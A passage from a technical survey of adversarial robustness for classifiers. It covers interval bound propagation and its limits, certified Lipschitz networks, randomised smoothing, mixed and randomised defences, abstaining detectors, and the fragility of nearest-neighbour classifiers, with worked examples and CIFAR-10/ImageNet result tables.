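$$\text{centre } Wc+b, \qquad \text{half-widths } |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU is applied to the two ends of each interval. Consider a network with two hidden values and one score:

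$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2), \qquad g = h_1+h_2-1.7.$$

The input is $(1, 0.5)$, the attacker may change each value by 0.1, and a positive score is correct.

| Quantity | Value without attack | True range | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| $h_1$ | 1.5 | 1.3 to 1.7 | 1.3 to 1.7 |
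| $h_2$ | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| $g$ | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.7 |

The score is positive throughout the box, but the interval method can't prove it. Both hidden values are also positive there, so $x_2$ cancels and the score is $2x_1-1.7$. The method treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as if they could reach their lowest values together, although one is lowest at $x_2 = 0.4$ and the other at $x_2 = 0.6$.

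In this example, the interval widths double at each linear layer, from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.8, so ten such layers would widen the box 1,024-fold. Dividing the first layer's weights by $\sqrt2$ makes it orthogonal, but the intervals still widen by a factor of $\sqrt2$, while an $\ell_2$ certificate would not lose anything.

Interval training minimises the loss at the worst scores in the final box. Since the widths depend on the absolute weights, training favours small weights and networks that do not rely on cancellation. Sometimes this removes only a wasteful way of writing a function. For example, a network that computed $2x_1-1.7$ directly would have exact bounds. In other cases, no version of the function can be analysed exactly, or training does not find one, and useful patterns are lost to keep the intervals narrow. Baader and colleagues describe this as strong regularisation that severely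 reduces natural accuracy.

Training with tighter bounds on the score has consistently given worse results than training with looser ones. Baader and colleagues cite an explanation by Jovanović and colleagues, who found that tighter bounds make the training loss less continuous or more sensitive to changes in the weights, and therefore harder to optimise.

### What interval proofs can express

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove that interval analysis fails on a dataset of three points. The points lie at −2, 0 and 2, with labels negative, positive and negative. An accurate classifier can withstand any attack with a budget below 1, and a ReLU network with one hidden layer can represent it. No ReLU network of any size allows interval analysis to prove this for all such budgets:

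1. A network with these properties must have a negative score just below −1 and just above 1, and a positive score between them. Its score is continuous, so it equals zero at both −1 and 1.
2. Mirman and colleagues show, operation by operation, that whenever a ReLU network gives the same output at two points on a line, interval analysis of some smaller interval strictly between them already includes that output.
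3. Some interval strictly inside −1 to 1 therefore has bounds that include zero. An attacker with a budget slightly below 1 can reach all of it from the middle point, so the proof fails at that budget.

Mirman and colleagues use this to explain the low certified accuracy of interval-trained networks. The theorem is too weak for that, because it concerns only budgets arbitrarily close to half the distance between the points. Baader, Mirman and Vechev had proved in 2020 that, for any continuous function on a bounded region, there is a ReLU network that approximates it and whose interval bounds are correct to within any chosen error, so a provable network for the three points exists at a budget of 0.9. On CIFAR-10, the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031 is less than a third of the largest budget that the measured distances allow, so the three-point theorem cannot account for the loss of accuracy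 there.

Mirman and colleagues prove a stronger limit for networks with one hidden layer. If points are two units apart with alternating labels and the budget $\alpha$ is at most 1, interval analysis cannot verify any such network on $\lceil 2/\alpha\rceil+5$ or more points, which is nine points at a budget of 0.5. These networks can classify any number of the points robustly, so the limit comes from requiring an interval proof.

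Baader and colleagues compare the interval method with tighter ones. For each method, they ask which piecewise linear functions can be represented by a ReLU network whose computed bounds are exact on every input box.

| Method | One input, monotone | One input, convex | One input, any shape | Several inputs, monotone and convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | no | no |
| DeepPoly (linear bounds for each unit) | yes | yes | open | no |
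| Triangle (tightest bounds for single units) | yes | yes | open | no |
| Joint bounds for several units | yes | yes | yes | not settled |

"No" means that at least one function of that kind has no suitable network. For interval bounds, the absolute value is one such function. The network $\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x)$ computes it, but on inputs from −1 to 1 the interval bounds are 0 to 2, although the true range is 0 to 1.

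No method that bounds one unit at a time gives exact bounds on every box, even for the maximum of two inputs. A network can compute the maximum as $\max(x,y) = y+\text{ReLU}(x-y)$. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so does the maximum, but the interval method gives an upper bound of 2. The triangle method bounds the ReLU by $(x-y+1)/2$, so the sum is at most $(x+y+1)/2$, which can reach 1.5. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for the maximum makes the triangle bounds exact on every box.

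These results concern exact bounds, while certification needs only bounds tight enough to show that the score keeps its sign. Together with the approximation theorem, they show that provable networks can exist but may have to avoid simple, efficient ways of computing a function. Baader and colleagues expect tighter methods to leave more functions available during training, if the optimisation problems can be solved. Changing the activation may not be enough, since absolute-value activations, which the three-point theorem does not cover, made neither training nor verification easier in preliminary experiments by Mirman and colleagues.

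### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Hu and colleagues report the highest deterministic $\ell_2$ results among the 1-Lipschitz networks they compare, except at the largest CIFAR-10 budget without generated images. Lai and colleagues list CIFAR-10 results for the original interval training method and three refinements, SABR, TAPS and STAPS. Later variants may do better.

The baselines for the ratios below are the best ordinary models in Bunzel's comparison, which have 99.50% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 91.00% on ImageNet. Their certified accuracy is set to zero because verification methods can prove very little about ordinary networks.

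| Dataset and classifier | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy | Norm and budget | Gain-to-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 85.0% | 73.2% | $\ell_2$, 36/255 | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt, 512 million, generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | $\ell_2$, 36/255 | 12.0 |
| The same network | 92.7% | 68.6% | $\ell_2$, 72/255 | 10.1 |
| The same network | 92.7% | 55.8% | $\ell_2$, 108/255 | 8.2 |
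| CIFAR-10, STAPS | 79.8% | 62.7% | $\ell_\infty$, 2/255 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10, SABR | 52.0% | 35.3% | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt, 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | $\ell_2$, 36/255 | 1.2 |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt, 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% | $\ell_2$, 1 | 0.4 |

The choice of baseline matters most for LipNeXt, the strongest CIFAR-10 network. LipNeXt loses 2.5 points compared with the ordinary network of Raghunathan and colleagues, which has 95.2% natural accuracy, and its ratio at 36/255 rises from 12 to 33. This comparison favors LipNeXt because the ordinary network was trained without extra images. On ImageNet, the losses of 34 and 50 points are too large for a different baseline to remove.

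The results of the two families differ partly because they are certified in different norms. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255 permits an $\ell_2$ change of up to about 111/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, so an $\ell_2$ certificate of that size would also cover the $\ell_\infty$ budget. LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of images at a slightly smaller $\ell_2$ budget, 108/255. STAPS certifies 62.7% at the $\ell_\infty$ budget, roughly 7 points more, but its natural accuracy is 12.9 points lower. The function class may not explain the whole difference, because only LipNeXt used generated images.

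Networks rank differently under attack than they do by certified accuracy. Lai and colleagues attacked their own 1-Lipschitz network, BRONet-L, which has 81.6% natural accuracy. Its accuracy under attack was 68.8% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255, compared with 65.9% for STAPS, and 21.0% at 8/255, compared with 35.7% for SABR. However, the interval-trained SABR network has 29.6 points lower natural accuracy than BRONet-L.

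Better training can recover some of the lost natural accuracy without reducing certified accuracy. At an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, the original interval method and SABR both certify 35.3% of images, but SABR has 52.0% natural accuracy and the original method 48.9%. Within the $\ell_2$ family, training for a larger margin often lowers natural accuracy by more than it raises certified accuracy. AOL, a 1-Lipschitz network from 2022, certifies 49.0% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 108/255, which is 3.1 points more than the 64-million-parameter LipNeXt network (45.9%), but its natural accuracy is 9.9 points lower (71.6% against 81.5%).

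### Limiting sensitivity only along attack directions

A Lipschitz bound limits a function's sensitivity in every direction, including directions that no attack would choose. In *Robustness of Agentic AI Systems via Adversarially-Aligned Jacobian Regularization*, Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026) propose limiting sensitivity only in the directions that attacks use. They consider AI agents, where the function is a policy that chooses an action based on the state of the environment, and the attacker disturbs that state. The constraint can also apply to a classifier's scores.

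Let $J(x)$ be the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. A global limit requires $\|J(x)\|_2 \le \gamma$ everywhere. Mumcu and Yilmaz instead run a gradient attack for several steps, record its position $x+\delta_t$ and its direction $u_t$ at each step, and require only

$$\|J(x+\delta_t)\,u_t\|_2 \le \gamma.$$

In training, Mumcu and Yilmaz would penalize the squared norm of $J(x+\delta_t)u_t$. Every function that meets the global limit also meets the directional one. They claim that the class of functions that meet the directional limit is strictly larger if, for a set of inputs with positive probability, the attack directions stay within a fixed proper subspace. Their proof lets a function vary quickly in directions outside that subspace. With $\gamma = 1$, for example, the function $(x_1, 10x_2)$ violates the global limit but meets the directional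 one if attacks change only $x_1$.

The condition is harder to meet than it looks, because the attack directions depend on the function. The attack follows the gradient of the loss, which for this function is

$$\left(\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial z_1},\; 10\,\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial z_2}\right),$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two outputs. Attacks stay along $x_1$ only if the loss does not respond to $z_2$ at those points. If it responds even slightly, the factor of 10 turns the attack towards $x_2$. The proof assumes that the directions stay fixed when the function becomes more sensitive, so it establishes the strict inclusion only where that holds.

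A larger class of functions does not necessarily give a better trade-off, because its lowest natural loss may be the same and the additional functions may be less robust. The directional limit gives no certificate, because an attacker could start elsewhere or follow a different rule. Béthune and colleagues argue that a global limit excludes no decision boundary unless the designer also requires a margin, which removes part of the motivation for using a directional limit in classifiers.

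Mumcu and Yilmaz also prove that, under smoothness assumptions, the directional limit stops the attack used in training from overshooting if the attack takes small enough steps. This could make adversarial training more stable. Their evidence is entirely theoretical, with no measurements of natural or robust accuracy. They note that computing the penalty for deep networks would require a lot of memory.

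## Smoothed, mixed and randomised classifiers

A designer can train ordinary networks and get stability from how a system combines their answers, instead of restricting every layer of a network. The system can take a vote over noisy copies of the input, weigh an accurate network's answer against a robust one's, or pick a network at random. It can also refuse to answer when an input looks suspicious.

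### A vote over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any base classifier $f$ into a smoothed classifier $g$. They add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input value and define $g(x)$ as the label that $f$ is most likely to give:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr[f(x+\xi) = c], \qquad \xi \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

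Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. No perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

changes the label, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Suppose that $\sigma = 0.5$ and that $f$ answers "panda" on 90% of noisy copies. No other label can then have a probability above 10%, and the radius is at least $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$. If $f$ answered "panda" on 99% of the copies, the radius would be 1.16, and at 60% it would be only 0.13.

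The proof for two classes looks for the base classifier that an attacker would most like to face:

1. When the attacker moves $x$ by $\delta$, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it.
2. Among all base classifiers that answer "panda" on a share $p_A$ of the original cloud, the worst one puts its other answers where the move adds the most probability, as far as possible in the direction of $\delta$. This is a linear classifier with its boundary at right angles to $\delta$, at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$.
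3. After the move, this classifier answers "panda" on a share $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$ of the copies. The share stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

The worst-case classifier has the assumed vote shares, so nobody can prove a larger radius from the shares alone. A particular network may still be stable far beyond that radius.

Smoothing also produces a Lipschitz-bounded score for any base network $f$. If $p(x)$ is the share of noisy copies of $x$ that $f$ gives a particular label, the score $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. In a two-class problem, the absolute value of this score is the certified radius, as is the absolute value of the output of the 1-Lipschitz networks of Béthune and colleagues.

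For a neural network, the vote shares have no exact formula, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. They guess the winning label from 100 noisy copies, then use 100,000 more to calculate a lower bound on its vote share. The certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, while prediction without a certificate needs only about 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds.

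### How the noise level trades accuracy for radius

More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote shares, but it also erases detail. Suppose a base classifier on a line outputs "positive" only within a distance $w$ of some point. The smoothed classifier outputs "positive" at that point only if more than half of the noise falls within $w$, which requires $w > 0.67\sigma$. If $w$ is smaller, the smoothed classifier never outputs "positive", even if the base classifier separated the classes perfectly.

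Cohen and colleagues measured the loss of natural accuracy on 500 ImageNet test images, using a 50-layer residual network as the base classifier. The ratios below, like those for LipNeXt, are relative to an ordinary model with 91.00% natural accuracy and a certified accuracy set to zero. That model is much more accurate than the 2019 base network, so the ratios understate what smoothing itself achieved.

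| Noise $\sigma$ | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy | $\ell_2$ budget | Gain-to-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 37% | 1 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 44% | 12% | 3 | 0.3 |

Cohen and colleagues also report 19% certified accuracy at a budget of 2 and attribute it to the network with $\sigma = 0.5$. But with 100,000 samples, that network's certified radius cannot exceed 1.91, so the figure probably comes from the network with $\sigma = 1$.

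At an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, the smoothed network of 2019 has higher natural and certified accuracy than the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt network, which reaches 41.0% and 22.4% respectively. However, LipNeXt's certificates hold with certainty, and each takes one evaluation of the network instead of 100,000.

Part of smoothing's advantage comes from leaving the base network unrestricted. Wong and colleagues had trained a small network to be verifiable, and this training drove many of its weights to zero. Cohen and colleagues compared that network with smoothed ones. A smoothed network of the same architecture had higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest radii, and a larger smoothed network did better at every radius.

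The base network must recognise noisy images, which ordinary training doesn't include. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on noisy copies of the training images. Since the theorem places no condition on $f$, a designer can instead put a denoising model in front of an ordinary classifier and treat the pair as $f$. The classifier then receives cleaned images, and the certificate covers the pair. The natural accuracy it retains depends on how well the denoiser restores the details that distinguish the classes.

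### Certificates in high dimension

The number of samples limits the radius. Even if all $n$ noisy copies receive the same label, the largest radius that the method can certify with error probability $\alpha$ is

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n}).$$

With $\alpha = 0.001$ and 100,000 samples, the largest certifiable radius is $3.81\sigma$, and certified accuracy drops abruptly to zero there. Certifying a radius of $5\sigma$ would take about 24 million samples, so a designer who wants a larger radius has to add noise.

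The noise is much longer than the perturbations it protects against. Its typical $\ell_2$ length in $d$ dimensions is $\sigma\sqrt d$. A 224 × 224 ImageNet image has 150,528 colour values, so at $\sigma = 0.25$ the typical length is 97, about 100 times the largest radius certifiable with 100,000 samples.

A higher dimension $d$ also weakens certificates against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. An attacker who shifts all $d$ values by $\varepsilon$ makes an $\ell_2$ change of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, so an $\ell_2$ radius $R$ guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of only $R/\sqrt d$. A better analysis of the same Gaussian vote cannot remove this factor, because the $\ell_2$ radius is already the largest that can be proved from the vote shares. On ImageNet, an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 covers an $\ell_\infty$ change of 0.33/255, which is a third of one brightness level. Covering the usual limit of 4/255 requires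 an $\ell_2$ radius of 6.1, which in turn requires $\sigma \ge 1.6$ with 100,000 samples, and natural accuracy has already fallen to 44% at $\sigma = 1$.

Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image gives a 56 × 56 image and divides the noise by four, so the larger image can have four times as much noise for the same loss of detail. The certified $\ell_2$ radius therefore grows fourfold, but so does $\sqrt d$, and the $\ell_\infty$ radius does not change.

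### Mixing an accurate and a robust network

A mixed classifier lets an accurate network correct the mistakes of a robust one. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, do this without training either network again:

1. Both networks process the input and produce a score for every class.
2. The system gives the accurate network's top class a probability of 1 and every other class 0.
3. It rescales the robust network's scores to mean 0 and variance 1, adds a constant, pushes low scores towards zero, and raises the results to a power while keeping their signs. It then multiplies them by another constant and converts them into probabilities.
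4. It adds the two sets of probabilities, with weight $1-\alpha$ on the accurate network and $\alpha$ on the robust one, and predicts the class with the highest total.

When the networks disagree, the mixed classifier outputs the robust network's label if the robust network gives that label a probability more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ above the probability it gives the accurate network's label. With $\alpha = 0.8$, this threshold is 0.25. Suppose the robust network misclassifies a cat as a dog, with probabilities 0.45 for "dog" and 0.40 for "cat". If the accurate network outputs "cat", the mixed classifier does too, because the gap of 0.05 is below the threshold. If an attack makes the accurate network output "dog" while the robust network gives 0.70 to "cat" and 0.20 to "dog", the mixed classifier still outputs "cat", because the gap of 0.50 is above the threshold.

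The method works because the robust network is usually more confident when it is right, a pattern Bai and colleagues found in many published robust models. These models' correct answers under attack typically had larger gaps than their mistakes on unaltered images, so one threshold can separate many of them. Step 3 widens the difference. Ordinary networks, by contrast, often make their most confident mistakes under attack, so step 2 discards the accurate network's confidence.

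Bai and colleagues searched 512 combinations of the constants and $\alpha$. They required 98.5% of the robust network's correct answers under attack to stay above the threshold on the CIFAR datasets, and 99% on ImageNet. From the combinations that met this requirement, they chose the one with the fewest natural mistakes above the threshold. About half of the robust network's mistakes on CIFAR-100 and two thirds on CIFAR-10 were still above it, so the accurate network was unlikely to correct them.

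The next table compares each mixture with its components. The robust accuracies come from AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, which Bai and colleagues adapted to the mixture. The ratios use the accurate network as the baseline.

| Dataset, $\ell_\infty$ budget | Classifier | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gain-to-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Accurate network | 98.50% | 0.00% | – |
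| | Robust network | 93.27% | 71.07% | 13.6 |
| | Mixture | 95.19% | 69.71% | 21.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Accurate network | 91.38% | 0.00% | – |
| | Robust network | 75.22% | 42.67% | 2.6 |
| | Mixture | 83.08% | 41.80% | 5.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Accurate network | 86.18% | 0.00% | – |
| | Robust network | 78.92% | 59.56% | 8.2 |
| | Mixture | 81.48% | 58.50% | 12.4 |

On CIFAR-100, mixing recovers nearly half of the natural accuracy that the robust network lost and reduces robust accuracy by less than one point. An earlier mixture of the same two networks, which used an additional trained network to set the weights, reached 85.21% natural but only 38.72% robust accuracy. Mixing requires more computation because every prediction uses both networks.

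Rounding the accurate network's probabilities to 0 and 1 removes the gradients that most attacks follow, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. Bai and colleagues therefore took their gradients from a smooth copy of the mixture. When they made the attack go through the full transformation of step 3 instead, the measured accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose to 42.97%, but a gradient-free attack broke 12 images that the gradient attacks had missed. It broke no additional images when the gradient attacks used the smooth copy.

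RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, lists 41.80% as the lowest known robust accuracy of the CIFAR-100 mixture. That figure comes from the original evaluation, and the leaderboard lists no later attack that lowered it. For MeanSparse, which also modifies an already trained robust network, the leaderboard records a drop from 44.78% to 42.25% under a better-adapted attack.

### Drawing a classifier at random

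A mixed classifier combines its networks the same way every time, so the attacker can search for a perturbation that defeats the combination. A defender can instead draw one classifier at random for each input. The attacker knows the classifiers and their probabilities but must choose a perturbation before the draw.

In this invented example, the attacker must choose one of two attacks for all inputs, and the entries are accuracies under attack:

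| Defender's choice | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Classifier B | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| A one third of the time, B otherwise | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the defender uses A with probability $q$, accuracy is $10q+70(1-q)$ per cent under one attack and $90q+30(1-q)$ per cent under the other. Worst-case accuracy is highest when these are equal, at $q = 1/3$.

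No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the defender chooses A, the attacker prefers attack 1. The defender then switches to B, the attacker switches to attack 2, and the defender returns to A. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* proves that its more general game has no equilibrium in fixed choices either, and that for any fixed classifier, some randomised classifier does better. On CIFAR-10, its randomised defence had 55% accuracy under a gradient attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for adversarial training. These are the paper's own measurements from 2020, and randomised defences are hard to test, so a better attack could reverse the order.

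An attacker who picks a separate perturbation for every input is more dangerous, because one perturbation may fool both classifiers. Divide the inputs into those where the attacker can fool only A (a share $a$), only B ($b$), either one but never both with the same perturbation ($c$), and both at once ($e$). The robust risks are then

$$\text{A: } a+c+e, \qquad \text{B: } b+c+e, \qquad \text{equal draw: } \tfrac12(a+b+c)+e.$$

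The equal draw has a lower robust risk than either fixed classifier exactly when $c > |a-b|$. With shares of 20%, 10%, 30% and 10%, the robust risk is 60% for A, 50% for B and 40% for the draw. If the same perturbations fool both classifiers, $c$ is zero and drawing at random gains nothing.

Choosing between the two CIFAR-100 networks above at random is less robust than mixing them at the same natural accuracy. To match the mixture's natural accuracy of 83.08%, the defender would have to choose the accurate network 49% of the time. An attacker who concentrated on that network would then reduce accuracy to about 39% at most, compared with 41.80% for the mixture. Attacks that also fooled the robust network could reduce the random classifier's accuracy to 22%.

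Each new random draw also gives the attacker another chance. A perturbation that succeeds half of the time has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries.

### When a fixed classifier does as well

Randomising gives the defender no advantage when there are two labels, the attacker is limited only by a budget, and the defender can choose from a rich enough class of classifiers. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the randomised classifier outputs "positive" at $x$. For any threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, define a fixed classifier that outputs "positive" wherever $h(x) > t$.

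1. For a positive input, let $m$ be the lowest value of $h$ that the attacker can reach. The randomised classifier then errs with probability $1-m$.
2. The fixed classifier makes a robust error on this input if $t$ is at least $m$, which holds for a share $1-m$ of all thresholds.
3. The same argument works for negative inputs, with the highest reachable value of $h$. The robust risk of the randomised classifier is therefore the average of the robust risks of the fixed ones, and at least one of them does as well.

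For an equal draw between A and B, there are only two such fixed classifiers. One answers "positive" when either A or B does, and the other only when both do. When A and B are linear, the region where both answer "positive" is usually a wedge, which no single linear classifier can represent. Randomising can therefore help a defender restricted to linear classifiers, but not one who can also choose wedges. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) likewise shows how to remove the randomness from classifiers that add noise to their inputs without losing performance.

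The stronger claim in *Randomization matters* therefore needs different assumptions, such as a penalty on the attacker for each attempt. Suppose that a positive and a negative input are equally common, and that the attacker can move either one to the same point between them. If the classifier always gives that point the same label, the attack succeeds on one of the two inputs. If it chooses the label by coin flip, each attack succeeds half of the time, so the robust error is 50% in both cases. But if the penalty is 0.6 times the attacker's gain from an error, the attacker still benefits from attacking the fixed classifier but not the randomised one.

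The argument also fails when some successful attacks are worth more than others. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, study spam and fraud detection, where attackers create the malicious inputs themselves and every false alarm harms the defender. They let the defender choose any classifier and find that equilibria exist only if both sides randomise.

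For example, a fraudster might gain 10 from an undetected large payment, 2 from an undetected small one, and nothing from a detected one. If the defender flags 80% of large payments at random and no small ones, the fraudster gains an average of 2 from either kind. Flagging more large payments would add false alarms without lowering the fraudster's best gain, since small payments would still yield 2. A fixed rule can't flag 80% of identical payments, because it has to flag all of them or none.

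Roussillon and Loiseau show that the defender needs only a small family of classifiers, even though the number of possible classifiers grows exponentially with the number of possible inputs. An optimal defence computes a detection probability for each input from a few parameters and flags the input if this probability exceeds a randomly drawn threshold. This family has VC dimension 1, so the defender can learn a good defence from relatively little data.

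### How often attacks have to occur

By the break-even formula from the introduction, a robust classifier with gain-to-cost ratio $G$ makes fewer mistakes than the accurate one once attackers alter more than $1/(1+G)$ of the inputs. For the CIFAR-100 networks, the mixture makes the fewest mistakes when attackers alter between about 17% and 90% of the inputs, with the accurate network best below that range and the robust network best above it. The upper limit is high because the robust network is only 0.87 points more accurate than the mixture under attack, but 7.86 points less accurate on unaltered inputs.

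Samsinger and colleagues also account for the cost of running each classifier. If the robust one costs more per input, they divide the extra cost by the value of correcting a mistake and add the result to the loss of accuracy. In the invented example from the introduction, if Defence A's extra running cost is worth one point of accuracy, its loss rises from 5 to 6 points and its break-even rate from 10% to 12%. The adjustment matters for smoothing, which runs its base network at least 100 times per prediction.

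Attackers also choose how often to attack. In Samsinger and colleagues' game, an attack is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds a break-even level $\mu$, which rises with the cost of an attack and the penalty for failure. Suppose $\mu$ is 70%. Attacks succeed 95% of the time against the baseline and 50% of the time against defence A, so attackers would always attack if the defender used only the baseline, and never if it used only defence A. In equilibrium, the defender uses the baseline for 44% of inputs and defence A for the rest, which makes the average success rate of attacks 70%. Attackers alter 10% of the inputs, the rate at which the two classifiers serve the defender equally well.

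Samsinger and colleagues expect $\mu$ to be close to zero in practice, because attacks take few resources and failed attacks usually go unpunished. Attackers then alter every input they can reach, and the defender's decision depends on what share of all inputs that is. Samsinger and colleagues consider a share as low as 1% realistic for some systems. At that share, the baseline makes fewer mistakes than defence A, so it is the better choice unless mistakes on altered inputs do much more harm than mistakes on unaltered ones.

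### Refusing to answer

A classifier can also refuse to label suspicious inputs. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, calls such a classifier a detector. A detector is robust at an input if it labels the unaltered version correctly and either correctly labels or refuses every altered version. Refusing an unaltered input counts as an error, so a detector cannot succeed by refusing everything.

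Allowing a classifier to refuse inputs doubles the perturbation size it can withstand on separated data. If two inputs with different labels lie one unit apart, a classifier that must always answer can withstand only perturbations shorter than 0.5, but a detector that answers only at those two inputs and refuses all others can withstand any perturbation shorter than 1.

Tramèr proves that a detector robust at $x$ to perturbations of size up to $\varepsilon$ always yields a classifier robust at $x$ to perturbations of size up to $\varepsilon/2$.

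1. If the detector answers at $\hat x$, the classifier gives the same answer, which is correct.
2. If the detector refuses, the classifier searches within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for an input that the detector does label, and copies that label. The search always succeeds, because $x$ itself lies within range.
3. Any input found in this way is at most $\varepsilon$ from $x$, where the detector never gives a wrong label.

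The classifier also has at least the detector's natural accuracy. Conversely, a classifier robust up to $\varepsilon/2$ becomes a detector robust up to $\varepsilon$ if it refuses every input whose predicted label changes within $\varepsilon/2$. The detector also refuses unaltered inputs close to the decision boundary, so its natural accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. For the robust CIFAR-100 network above, natural accuracy would fall from 75.22% to about 43%. In return, the detector would either classify those 43% of inputs correctly or refuse them under perturbations up to 16/255, instead of the classifier's 8/255.

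Limits that apply to every classifier therefore also apply to detectors, but at twice the budget. On the weak-feature distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier with 99% natural accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy at a budget of $2\eta$, and the same limit applies to a detector at $4\eta$. Tramèr states that such limits apply to detectors at half the classifier's budget, but the construction supports this only at twice the classifier's budget.

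The construction does not give a usable classifier, because searching a neighbourhood exhaustively takes far too long for a neural network. Tramèr instead uses it to check published claims. One detector was reported to have 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.9, which would imply a slow classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30% at that budget. The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far better than any known at the time, and most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks not designed to evade them.

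These claims could still be true if unlimited computation at prediction time made robust classification much easier. Tramèr doubts that it would, because adversarially trained networks already fit their training images almost perfectly under attack and seem to be limited more by data than by computation. Certified results are consistent with the factor of two. One classifier had 39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, and a separately developed detector had 37% at twice that budget, 8/255.

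Counting every refusal of an altered input as a success is reasonable when the system can pass the input to a person, but it overstates robustness when the attacker only wants to stop the system from working. Smoothed classifiers are vulnerable to such an attacker, because a perturbation that brings the vote close to a tie can make them abstain, even within the certified radius. On unaltered ImageNet images, Cohen and colleagues' predictor abstained 12% of the time with 100 noisy copies of each image and 1% with 10,000.

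## Nearest-neighbour classifiers and decision trees

Randomised smoothing gives only a lower bound on the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label. A designer can compute this distance exactly for some simpler classifiers, including nearest-neighbour classifiers and decision trees. A nearest-neighbour classifier takes a vote among the $k$ closest training examples. A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf, which holds a label. Both are common on tabular data, such as medical or financial records.

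### Computing the exact distance

Both kinds of classifier divide the input space into regions with flat sides and give every input in a region the same label. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, use this to find the nearest adversarial example to an input. For each region with a different label than the input, they solve a small convex optimisation problem to find the closest point, then take the closest of these points.

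A one-nearest-neighbour classifier has one region per training example, and a decision tree has one per leaf, so the search is fast. With three neighbours and 2,000 examples, there may be 1.3 billion regions. A hundred trees with 32 leaves each have up to $10^{150}$ combinations of leaves. In such cases, Yang and colleagues search only regions that contain nearby training examples, which gives an upper bound on the distance.

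For a one-neighbour classifier that separates T-shirts from shirts, the exact method found adversarial examples at an average $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.029. The best of three earlier attacks found them at an average distance of 0.080, which overstates the classifier's stability nearly threefold.

### Why a fixed number of neighbours is fragile

Suppose 90% of inputs are positive in every part of the input space. The Bayes classifier always predicts "positive" and has 90% natural and robust accuracy. A one-neighbour classifier is right when the input and its nearest neighbour have the same label, which happens 82% of the time. But as the training set grows, examples of both labels lie very close to every input, so an attacker can move the input next to one with the wrong label. Robust accuracy therefore falls towards zero, however small the attacker's perturbation budget.

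Using three neighbours raises natural accuracy to 87.8% but only delays the fall in robust accuracy. The attacker needs a place where the three closest examples are all negative. A given group of three has a one in a thousand chance of being all negative, but a large training set has thousands of separate groups close to every input. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) prove in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* that the same happens for every fixed $k$ wherever the labels are noisy and their probabilities change continuously.

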